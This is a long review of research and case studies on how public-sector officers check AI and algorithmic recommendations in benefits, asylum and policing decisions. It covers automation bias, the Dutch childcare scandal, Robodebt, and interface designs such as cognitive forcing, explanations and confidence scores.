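On easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowered scores by about 50 points, while a correct one raised them by only about ten. The chatbot would have to be right more than four times in five to avoid lowering scores overall. This is a rough estimate, since only four of the 35 questions were easy. A real chatbot may well be that accurate, because the models rarely got easy questions wrong. But an agency that buys an assistant for difficult questions should also check how it affects staff's answers to questions they can already answer without it.

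Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy and their impression of it was 0.04, and they reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, with no significant difference by quality. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had almost no resolution. Caseworkers who trust this way accept errors from a poor chatbot and disregard correct answers from an excellent one. Gosciak and colleagues consider the disregarded answers the larger problem, which is reasonable for a very accurate chatbot. They call the levelling-off an "AI underreliance plateau".

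However, the caseworkers had little opportunity to do better, because the researchers had asked them not to use Google or any other tool. They had to judge each suggestion from memory. An officer with a policy manual could look up the rule, but would first have to suspect that the chatbot was wrong. The suggestions did not save time either. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

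Nava's chatbot, which inspired the experiment, answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 per cent of a subset when it had to answer in its own words. Nava also tried the chatbot in real work. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that 61 caseworkers in six organisations had access for 14 weeks to the chatbot, which drew on approved sources and linked to them. About 65 per cent of the caseworkers used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use fell over time.

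Use was highest where staff took an active part in training and managers kept encouraging them. Caseworkers may need help only with unusual questions, so low use is not necessarily a failure. Chen and colleagues also say that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, but that estimate comes from the experiment, in which a suggestion appeared beside every question. A caseworker who consults the chatbot once a week will gain much less.

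### Drafts for unemployment adjudicators

Adjudicators who decide unemployment claims in Colorado often have to ask the worker and the employer why the job ended. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions, and they describe its trial in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026). Claimants' data could not leave the state's secure system, so the researchers used a small version of Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, and trained it further on the agency's past cases.

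Eight adjudicators worked through old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. The agency's quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the adjudicators had produced with the tool.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. But it saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance (p = .8), and reviewers showed no clear preference for the questionnaires adjudicators wrote with it (p = .37). The tool sped up cases that were already quick. In complicated cases, adjudicators spent the time they saved editing the draft. Their questionnaires also grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, so claimants and employers had slightly more to answer.

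The adjudicators edited most of the model's drafts, used 22 per cent unchanged and discarded about 1 per cent. Reviewers preferred the edited versions to the model's own. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias in these results. That conclusion goes a little too far, because adjudicators who reword the questions on the screen may still fail to notice that one is missing. The trial included no deliberately flawed drafts to test whether they would notice.

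A before-and-after comparison could have made the tool look much better, because it would have attributed to the software the effects of other differences between the trial and the agency's ordinary work. In 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited questionnaire 54 per cent of the time and the one the agency had originally sent 31 per cent of the time (p = .1), so an agency might have concluded that the model outperformed its staff. But the adjudicators in the trial also beat the original questionnaires when they worked without the tool, by 56 to 26 per cent. They had no backlog to clear, had a more convenient screen and knew that someone was studying their work. They may also have been more skilled than the agency's average adjudicator.

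Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Their questionnaires did improve with it, which closed a gap between them and their colleagues. Two people are too few to base a policy on, but the Los Angeles caseworkers also gained most on the questions they knew least about.

### Minutes saved and work done

The Colorado adjudicators approved of a tool that saved them four seconds, which is a reason to be careful with surveys. In late 2024, the UK government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A later evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that time savings had made the department more productive. Both findings could be right if people saved time on emails and spent it on something the department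 did not measure. The civil servants could also have been wrong about the time they saved, since they were estimating from memory.

Experiments at two central banks measured performance directly. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland answered questions about documents and analysed data, some with an app built on a language model. The app helped with the documents but not with the data. The data result may already be out of date, because the experiment took place in May 2024 and current models are much better at data analysis. At the National Bank of Slovakia, Marsal and Perkowski (2025), in *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, found large improvements in quality and efficiency.

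Neither experiment involved decisions about people's cases. Their results make it plausible that a language model can help an officer find a rule in a long document, but they don't show whether the officer will notice when the model has missed an exception.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which officers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than officers without them, a saving of 32 per cent. The officers logged these times themselves. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results for both groups.

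The finding on quality is less reassuring than it seems, because technical specialists read all the summaries before the officers did and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show what officers would have done with those summaries. Officers told interviewers that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are not good judges of this, as the experiment with medical terms showed.

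In April 2026, the department extended the tool to all asylum caseworkers. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by a campaign group that wants the department to suspend the tool, identifies the model as GPT-4o. Specialists now check only a sample of the summaries. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22 per cent of 203 summaries failed their first assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second stage failed there. This failure rate is higher than the pilot's, but the specialists may have applied a different test, so it does not prove that the tool got worse.

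Open Rights Group complains that the specialists checked only about 0.3 per cent of summaries, a figure based on an estimated caseload. Such a small share hardly matters for measuring how often summaries fail. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between 17 and 28 per cent. But the small share matters a great deal to an applicant with a bad summary, because the officer is almost certainly the only person who might catch the error.

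The specialists' test may also understate omissions. According to the department's explanation, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if it doesn't help the reader get oriented in the case or if it scores badly on factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on that alone cannot fail it. The cleaner's summary could therefore pass, since it would be consistent with the payslips and an officer might find it useful.

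The department responds that the summary is only an aid. In Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson says the tools "do not make decisions on claims". Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Asylum* (2026) that officers must read all the evidence before they decide.

Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved because officers spent less time on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is slightly too strong, because an officer who already knows the outline of a story can read 50 pages faster without skipping any. But the summaries in the pilot gave no page references, so officers could not use them to find the relevant passages. The evaluation also reports only how long officers took, not how much of the transcript they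 read.

Officers have reason to skim the transcript. The borders inspector, John Tuckett, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that about 84 per cent of the officers who answered a survey thought senior managers put quantity before quality. An officer under that pressure could obey the rule by scrolling through the transcript after reading the summary.

The national figures do not yet show the promised speed. According to Open Rights Group's calculation, reported by Electronic Immigration Network, officers have made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29 per cent. These figures are poor evidence that the tool slows anyone down, because the backlog had already shrunk considerably, leaving fewer cases to decide. They do suggest that 23 minutes of reading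 is a small part of an applicant's wait.

### From interpreting to verifying

In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in the AI register that Canada's government published in November 2025. They argue that tools that summarise and retrieve information shift an officer's discretion "from interpretation to verification". One system in the register highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The officer still assesses the application, but starts from the details the software has selected as essential.

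A model might summarise the claim of a worker who quit a job to nurse a dying parent as "resigned for family reasons". An officer who checks that summary against the file will find that it is true. But whether the worker had good reason to leave depends on how ill the parent was, who else could have helped and whether the employer offered leave. An officer who reads the worker's own account has to consider these facts, which the summary could omit and still be accurate.

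Das and colleagues inferred the shift from what departments wrote in the register and did not observe officers at work. The Colorado trial offers some evidence against it, because adjudicators there edited most of the drafts and chose which topics to pursue. But they had no backlog. Most of the Canadian systems also do other jobs. About 86 per cent serve the government's own staff, and only 21 per cent use personal information.

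The register entries rarely describe how departments train people to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many do not mention uncertainty, even for systems that summarise or classify text. An officer who used to interpret files and now checks summaries needs to know what the model tends to leave out, and would not learn this from a description of how much time the tool saves.

### When agents complete the whole case

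AI agents could take a claim from application to finished decision, but the tools in current pilots mostly handle one part of that process. In December 2025, Nava was piloting one tool that fills in benefits applications from several sources and another that checks whether documents meet the requirements. The Canadian register includes a system that finds employment insurance cases where a recalculation would change nothing, and another that verifies identity documents for people who need a social insurance number. A report on central-bank staffing, summarised by Altiorem, describes copilots that draft reports and help with code, and presents more autonomous agents as a scenario to plan for.

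An agency could connect such tools. For the cleaner's claim, one agent would copy the three months' earnings into the application without the note about back pay. A second would confirm that the payslips were genuine and matched those figures. A third would summarise the file and work out the average, and a fourth would draft a polite, well-reasoned letter about the reduced award. An officer who compared the letter with the summary, and the summary with the application, would find no discrepancies, because each agent had built on the first one's omission.

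Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of the four agents is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, only about 81 per cent of cases will be free of error. Having the agents check one another could raise that share, but by much less if they run on the same model and tend to miss the same errors.

If an officer has to approve every finished case, the time it takes to read a file limits how many cases the agency can process. An officer who needs 40 minutes per file can properly check about ten in a seven-hour day, even if the agents complete 200. The agency would have to employ 20 officers to check all 200, which would use up much of the saving, or accept that officers will approve most cases unread.

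The agency could instead have the agents refer difficult cases to an officer, but they might not refer the cleaner's claim because it would look simple. Or officers could audit a random sample, as the Home Office's specialists do with asylum summaries. If they find that agents often miss back pay, the agency can correct the fault for everyone, but most claimants would still receive a decision that no person had examined. Officers would do useful work under either arrangement, but they would no longer make the critical decision in each case, which is the pilot's role in Sellen and Horvitz's account.

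Officers who do review finished cases could phone the cleaner to ask why one month's pay was so much higher than the others, instead of rereading the agents' documents. The answer would come from outside the chain of agents, so it could expose a mistake that all the documents shared.

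## Why does review become routine sign-off in some agencies?

An officer who can spot a wrong recommendation may still lack the time, information or authority to correct it. Courts, auditors and inquiries have examined several systems in which serious harm occurred even though people were supposed to check the algorithm's output. They documented working conditions that experiments usually leave out.

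### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s, the Dutch benefits agency wrongly ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefit, often more than they could afford. The agency used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefit to check manually. A letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains how the model worked. Before each month's payments, it gave every pending application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2. The agency sent the highest-scoring applications to its officers, with the number depending on how many officers were available.

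The model's inputs included income, debts and the distance between home and nursery. Until October 2018, they also included whether an applicant for childcare benefit had Dutch nationality, a use of the information that the data protection authority later ruled unlawful and discriminatory. A second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), reports that the model disproportionately selected single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality.

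The model did not recommend a decision. Officers did not see its score or learn why an application had reached them, so they cannot have deferred to the score. They compared each application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. If the applicant did not send the documents, or the agency failed to record them properly, the applicant could wrongly lose money.

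Until the end of 2019, the agency also applied the law very strictly. An officer could stop and reclaim a parent's childcare benefit because a small part of the parent's own contribution was unpaid. For example, a parent who received €9,000 in benefit and had to add €3,000, but paid only €2,900, could lose the whole €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, so even an officer who reviewed a case carefully could reach the same harsh result.

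The agency later studied its officers' decisions in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Officers had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the nearly 93,000 applications the model had selected. That figure included benefits stopped because papers were missing, so it did not prove that the model was good at finding errors, though a manager could easily have read it that way. The agency also used officers' decisions to retrain the model, which could therefore learn to treat an application as wrong because it resembled one with a lost payslip. The agency added some randomly selected applications to the training data, which would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

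The law required officers to send a letter asking for documents, then a reminder, before stopping a benefit. The study checked a sample of files to see whether they had done so.

| Files in the sample | Officer asked for documents | No full reply | Officer sent a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 childcare files selected by the model | 448 | 221 | 71 |
| 600 childcare files from another type of check | 499 | 197 | 14 |
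| 600 rent files selected by the model | 423 | 186 | 44 |

Officers had stopped the benefit in 100 of the sampled childcare files selected by the model. Eighty-eight of the 100 applicants had not fully answered the first letter, and only six of those 88 received a reminder. Officers telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as the nursery, in 15 of the 100 cases.

The study found no sign that officers treated applicants more harshly when the model had selected them. This is a poor defence of the review, because officers rarely sent reminders in the other childcare checks either. The model selected applicants for a process that was harsh for everyone who went through it. The study examined only the procedure, not whether individual decisions were right.

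Complaints did little to expose the problem. Applicants filed only 3,700 objections and 334 appeals against decisions on the 93,000 applications. In the sample of childcare files selected by the model, 67 applicants objected or asked for a revision, and 46 succeeded. People with strong cases were probably more likely to object, so this success rate does not mean that two-thirds of all the cuts were wrong.

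The model was only one part of the scandal. It selected more than 80,000 people, and the Dutch authorities have recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. Many other victims came to the agency's attention through fraud investigations into childminding agencies and their customers.

### Clerks and police who kept the score

Officers in Poland and Spain saw the algorithm's result and could change it. From 2014, Polish job centres put unemployed people into three categories based on their answers to 24 questions. The category determined what help a person could get, and people in the third category, rated furthest from finding work, got little. Officers changed the category in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to a 2015 study by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

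Panoptykon said clerks left the computer's category unchanged because they had too little time, feared trouble with their superiors and thought the computer was objective. The fear of superiors suggests that some clerks disagreed with the category but didn't change it. Clerks also entered the answers, so some may have influenced the result before the computer calculated it, and the 0.58 per cent would not include them. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified the data it could use. The government abolished the system in 2019.

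Police in Spain used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who had reported domestic violence would be abused again. An officer filled in a questionnaire, and the software produced one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, which helped determine how much protection the woman got. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. They kept the software's result in about 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, which had no access to the system. Eticas concluded that software meant to advise the police was in practice deciding with little human oversight.

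An underestimate could be fatal. In 2020, a Spanish court ordered the state to compensate the family of a woman whose husband had killed her after police recorded her risk as negligible. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low in 55 of them.

Despite those figures, the software seems to have distinguished higher risks from lower ones, which would give officers a sensible reason to keep most of its results. The same newspaper reported that 83 per cent of women with active cases were in the two lowest categories. If those categories held 83 per cent of the women and 56 per cent of the victims, women in the higher categories were nearly four times as likely to die. This comparison is rough, because the figures cover different periods and police protection probably saved some of the women with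 high scores.

A 95 per cent acceptance rate can therefore result from good or bad review, as it did in the two offices that accepted equal shares of their recommendations. To judge the Spanish police, we would need to know whether the women whose risk level they raised were in more danger than those whose level they left unchanged. The Polish rate is harder to defend, because fewer than one case in a hundred was changed, and a questionnaire would have to be remarkably accurate to need so few corrections.

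### What happened when agencies removed the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what a human check can contribute. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported with their tax records. Previously, an officer usually investigated a mismatch before the agency demanded money, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. From 2015, the agency largely removed this step and left people to disprove the debts themselves. It had handled about 20,000 mismatches a year, and was soon sending up to 20,000 letters a week.

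The scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, much as the benefits software averaged the hotel cleaner's earnings. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging the A$26,000 total gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while claiming. An officer with the payslips would have seen at once that the earnings came before the claim.

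The Federal Court found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The royal commission that reported in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also heard from staff who had recognised the problem and warned their superiors, which suggests that officers can understand an algorithm's mistake and still have no power to correct it.

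Michigan's MiDAS software, introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment benefit fraud, allows a rough comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement. The state reviewed about 22,000 fraud accusations that the software had made alone and found that 93 per cent were wrong. In another group of about 31,000, in which staff had some involvement, 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference. Even with staff involved, the error rate was too high for the system to be safe. Dedyaev notes that Michigan switched the system on with a single administrative decision, but needed nine years and a $20 million settlement to undo the damage.

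### Why accepting is easier than overriding

These systems all became well known because they failed. Few inquiries examine offices where officers correct the software's errors, so these cases cannot show how often human review fails. They also cannot prove which working condition caused a failure, because offices where review worked may have had equally heavy caseloads. But they suggest several ways an agency can discourage its officers from checking.

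The most obvious reason is lack of time. An officer who has to close 35 files in a seven-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the officer on the cleaner's file notices the unusual £1,500 month and spends an extra hour phoning the employer and recalculating the award, the officer will close only 30 files that day. A manager's report that counts only closed files will show the shortfall but won't record the mistake the officer prevented.

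Agency-wide targets can have a similar effect. Dedyaev argues that welfare agencies drift toward control because they can count the money they save and the violations they detect within a budget cycle, while the harm they prevent is much harder to count. The Australian government expected Robodebt to save more than A$1 billion. By that measure, an officer who cancelled a false debt made the scheme look less successful.

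Some agencies also make officers justify overriding a recommendation but not accepting one. In Allegheny County, for example, call screeners needed a supervisor's approval to depart from some of the software's recommendations. Such a rule is reasonable because overrides can be mistaken or prejudiced, but officers learn that accepting a recommendation saves them paperwork. If they accept 980 of 1,000 recommendations and explain only the other 20, the agency will have no record of whether anyone examined the 980.

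Officers can't easily challenge a score if they don't know the reasons for it. Poland's labour ministry refused to disclose how the system turned answers into points, and Panoptykon had to go to court to find out. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) criticises the Dutch agency for giving its officers no information about why the model had given a high risk score.

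Hiding the score can also help, because an officer who does not see it cannot be swayed by it. But the Dutch officers had no score to question and no particular concern to investigate. If they had known that the model selected a family because of the distance to its nursery, they could have asked about that and closed the file. An officer who is not told why a family was selected may look for whatever is easiest to find, such as a missing document.

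Fear of blame can discourage officers from overriding a recommendation even when they have time and information. An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the software, but one who overrides a correct recommendation is personally at fault. The Polish clerks' fear of their superiors fits this pattern, as does Albright's finding that judges granted lenient bail more often when a recommendation shielded them from blame. The pattern fits VioGén less well, because Spanish officers seldom raised a woman's risk level even though they were unlikely to be blamed for too much caution. Their workload or confidence in the software may explain more of their behaviour.

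### The moral crumple zone

The protection an officer gets from agreeing with the software may disappear when an error becomes public. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human in an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened.

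One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators made serious mistakes and initially received much of the blame, although the control room had given them misleading information.

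A benefits officer who signs the cleaner's reduced award could be in a similar position. The agency chose the software, set the target of 35 files a day and decided what the screen would show. If a newspaper takes up the case, the agency can still accurately say that an officer made the decision. Dedyaev cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that such oversight often fails to provide meaningful control and may instead make the software's output look legitimate.

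Officers may feel less responsible for a decision than their signature makes them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a "moral buffer", a sense of distance from a decision that comes from the impression that the machine is in charge. An officer who feels this distance may check less carefully and then be surprised to be blamed. Threatening officers with more blame could counteract the feeling, but it would not give them more time or let them see the reasons for a score.

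Elish's idea is an interpretation of a few accidents, and it does not establish how often the wrong person is blamed. In the best-known welfare scandals, much of the blame eventually fell on people in senior positions. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, and the Australian royal commission strongly criticised ministers and senior officials. But both scandals involved very large numbers of people and years of investigation. A single wrong award is much less likely to lead anyone to examine how the agency organised the work.

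### The claims that nobody opens

Even an agency with careful officers can make an omission error of its own if its selection software passes over the wrong claims.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing software of this kind on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the model helps identify claims for review, while staff make all the decisions. The test concerns Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether a claimant is receiving the correct amount. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claimant may be receiving too much or too little. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says officials expect to review more than two million people by the end of the decade.

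Parliament has received little information about whom such models select. In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristics such as race or disability. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

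That answer could be true even if software selects the claims that officers then refer to investigators. It lists Targeted Case Reviews among the department's measures against fraud and error. According to an earlier answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2024), the department used "advanced analytics" to find claims for officers to review, including in those reviews. The assurance that staff make every decision therefore doesn't show whether the software sends them a fair selection of claims.

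Officers can decide every claim they review correctly and the outcome can still be unfair if the software selects claims unfairly. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each include 300 people with a wrong award. The software sends officers 500 claims from the first group and 100 from the second, and half of the claims in each batch are wrong. Officers correct 250 awards in the first group and 50 in the second. The agency's records now show five times as many errors in the first group, although both groups started with the same number. If the agency retrains the software on those records, the software may send even more people from the first group for review.

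Case selection also affects which mistakes an agency finds. A model trained mainly on past overpayments will tend to select people who may owe the agency money, and few people the agency owes. Even if reviewers can correct underpayments, they may rarely find one.

The department already uses machine learning to look for fraud in Universal Credit advances, which are loans to claimants waiting for their first payment. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter from the department to MPs, gives the department's estimates of this fraud as £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen at all. The department has no formal programme of random checks on advances that would measure it exactly. Without such checks, if officers find fewer frauds, there may be less fraud, or the model may have become worse at selecting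 it.

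## Which designs help officers catch wrong recommendations?

An officer who has time to check a claim may still approve a wrong recommendation if the screen makes approval the obvious next step. Researchers have tried many ways to redesign that step, mostly with online workers doing short tasks. The designs that helped people reject wrong advice often slowed them down or made them reject some good advice too.

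### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is anything that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others, depending on the forcing function, had to answer before seeing it, click a button to see it or wait 30 seconds for it.

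| Picked out the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the meals where the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72 to 67 per cent on the meals where the AI was right. A benefits agency might accept that trade-off if wrongly reduced awards do more harm than mistaken overrides of correct recommendations.

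The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but a 30-second delay takes much less of officers' time than having them decide every claim before they see the recommendation.

Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people dislike the designs that help them most, but the forcing designs scored only slightly lower for liking (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), a difference that was not statistically significant. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, another researcher expects professionals to tolerate more friction when the stakes are high, and users to abandon such systems when decisions are routine. A benefits claim is high-stakes for the claimant but routine for the officer, so it is hard to predict how officers would react.

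Forcing may also help some people more than others. Only participants who enjoy demanding mental work got significantly better at naming both the right ingredient and the right replacement, though they and the other participants improved about equally at picking out the ingredient. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between the same two types of people in a loan-approval study, so an agency has little reason to select officers for this trait.

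Other experiments are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, notes that forcing worsened automation bias in some studies. People can also become attached to their first answer, which may be why late risk scores changed so few decisions in Douglas County.

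### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation is supposed to help an officer see when the software's reasoning is faulty. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers. They judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. Those who worked with an AI, which was about as accurate as they were, saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review.

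Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They seem to have found the explanation persuasive either way. On the book reviews, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

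*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that an explanation helps only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task unaided. In its experiment, people looked for the right exit from a maze with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. In some versions, a highlighted line showed the AI's route, and the line went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

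The line made people less likely to accept wrong answers in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones, which they could solve fairly easily without it. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following them took too much work. In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people will reject advice when its error is obvious.

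The hotel cleaner's claim shows how hard this is to copy in an office. Suppose the software explains its proposal by saying that the cleaner's average income is £1,100 and the limit for a full award is £1,000. The arithmetic is correct, so the officer sees no sign of a mistake. A list of individual payments, with £600 labelled "back pay", would work much more like the blue line, because the officer could see which payment had raised the average.

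Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also favour explanations that prompt people to verify the advice. They reviewed 35 journal studies and found that explanations often made a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Their search excluded conference papers, so the paper by Bansal and colleagues is separate evidence for the same conclusion. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, Dutch police officers trusted recommendations about equally with and without explanations.

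*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of the AI's bias instead of its reasoning. Forty-eight members of the American public made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The chart did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or how accurate they were (about 60 per cent), but it made the system harder to use.

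The paper's title refers to a different result. The average gap between participants' accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when they worked alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But each person made eight decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60 per cent of the time for both groups would, on average, show gaps of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from counting more decisions. The researchers considered this problem and concluded from a simulation that it would not matter.

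### Showing how sure the software is

Officers with limited checking time can use confidence scores to decide which recommendations to check first. On each of the two review tasks in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was wrong about eight of the 50 reviews, and seven of those eight were among the 25 with the lowest confidence scores.

It is less clear that people use the scores this way. Everyone who received a recommendation in that experiment also saw its confidence score, so the results cannot show what the scores added. One of the designs tested by Buçinca and colleagues displayed the AI's confidence when it was low, and people who used it did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

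Bansal and colleagues also tried a design that presented the case for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. It made people agree with the AI less often on those items but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. People may have become more suspicious without knowing which answer was right.

Confidence scores are easy to display but take work to get right. The language model that judged the reviews produced misleading scores until the researchers adjusted them against known answers. An agency would have to adjust its scores against audited claims, and do so again when the benefit rules changed. Software that averages the cleaner's pay by a fixed formula might report full confidence in its result. A measured error rate, such as "wrong on one in ten claims with irregular earnings", would be a more useful warning.

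### Advice where officers need it

Officers don't need help with every claim. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) argues that an organisation should choose the advice that leads to the best final decisions, even if different advice would be more accurate by itself. The paper tests the idea on 1,083 people in a hiring game.

Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants for jobs in engineering, sales or communications. They saw which job the applicant wanted. The algorithm gave advice without that information, using the applicant's personality type, which participants couldn't see. Every engineering applicant was a good hire, so participants needed advice only about the sales and communications applicants.

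| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| The same approach, but no advice for some personality types | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
| The same approach, but no advice for some personality types | 80.1% |

The standard algorithm alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time, and people who used it were no more accurate on average. Withholding some of its advice helped a little. Designing the advice for the uncertain cases helped more. This made the advice wrong for some engineers, but participants could usually correct those errors themselves. The difference between the two best designs was not statistically significant.

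An agency could apply this by developing its software mainly for claims with irregular earnings and leaving claims with regular wages to officers. It would first need to know which claims officers get right unaided, and officers would need to know when to disregard the advice. The participants had a chart that showed exactly how job and personality type determined who was a good hire. No agency has anything as clear. Even with the chart, 376 of the 961 people who received advice failed at least one question about how their algorithm worked.

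A more drastic option is to give officers the evidence without a recommendation. Support for this is mostly indirect. In the experiment with the robotic arm, people who steered along a misleading line coped much better than people who had handed over control. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which showing people an AI's whole solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers more than showing them part of it. A complete solution may give people more to check. Withholding recommendations also loses the benefit of the right ones, which was large for the Los Angeles caseworkers.

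### Test cases, accountability and training

Airports keep baggage screeners alert by projecting pictures of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags, then telling the screeners whether they spotted them. An agency could plant wrong recommendations in the same way. If the software is 99 per cent accurate and an officer reviews 20 recommendations a day, the officer will see a real error about once a week. With one planted error added each day, the officer would see about six errors a week, and the workload would rise by 5 per cent.

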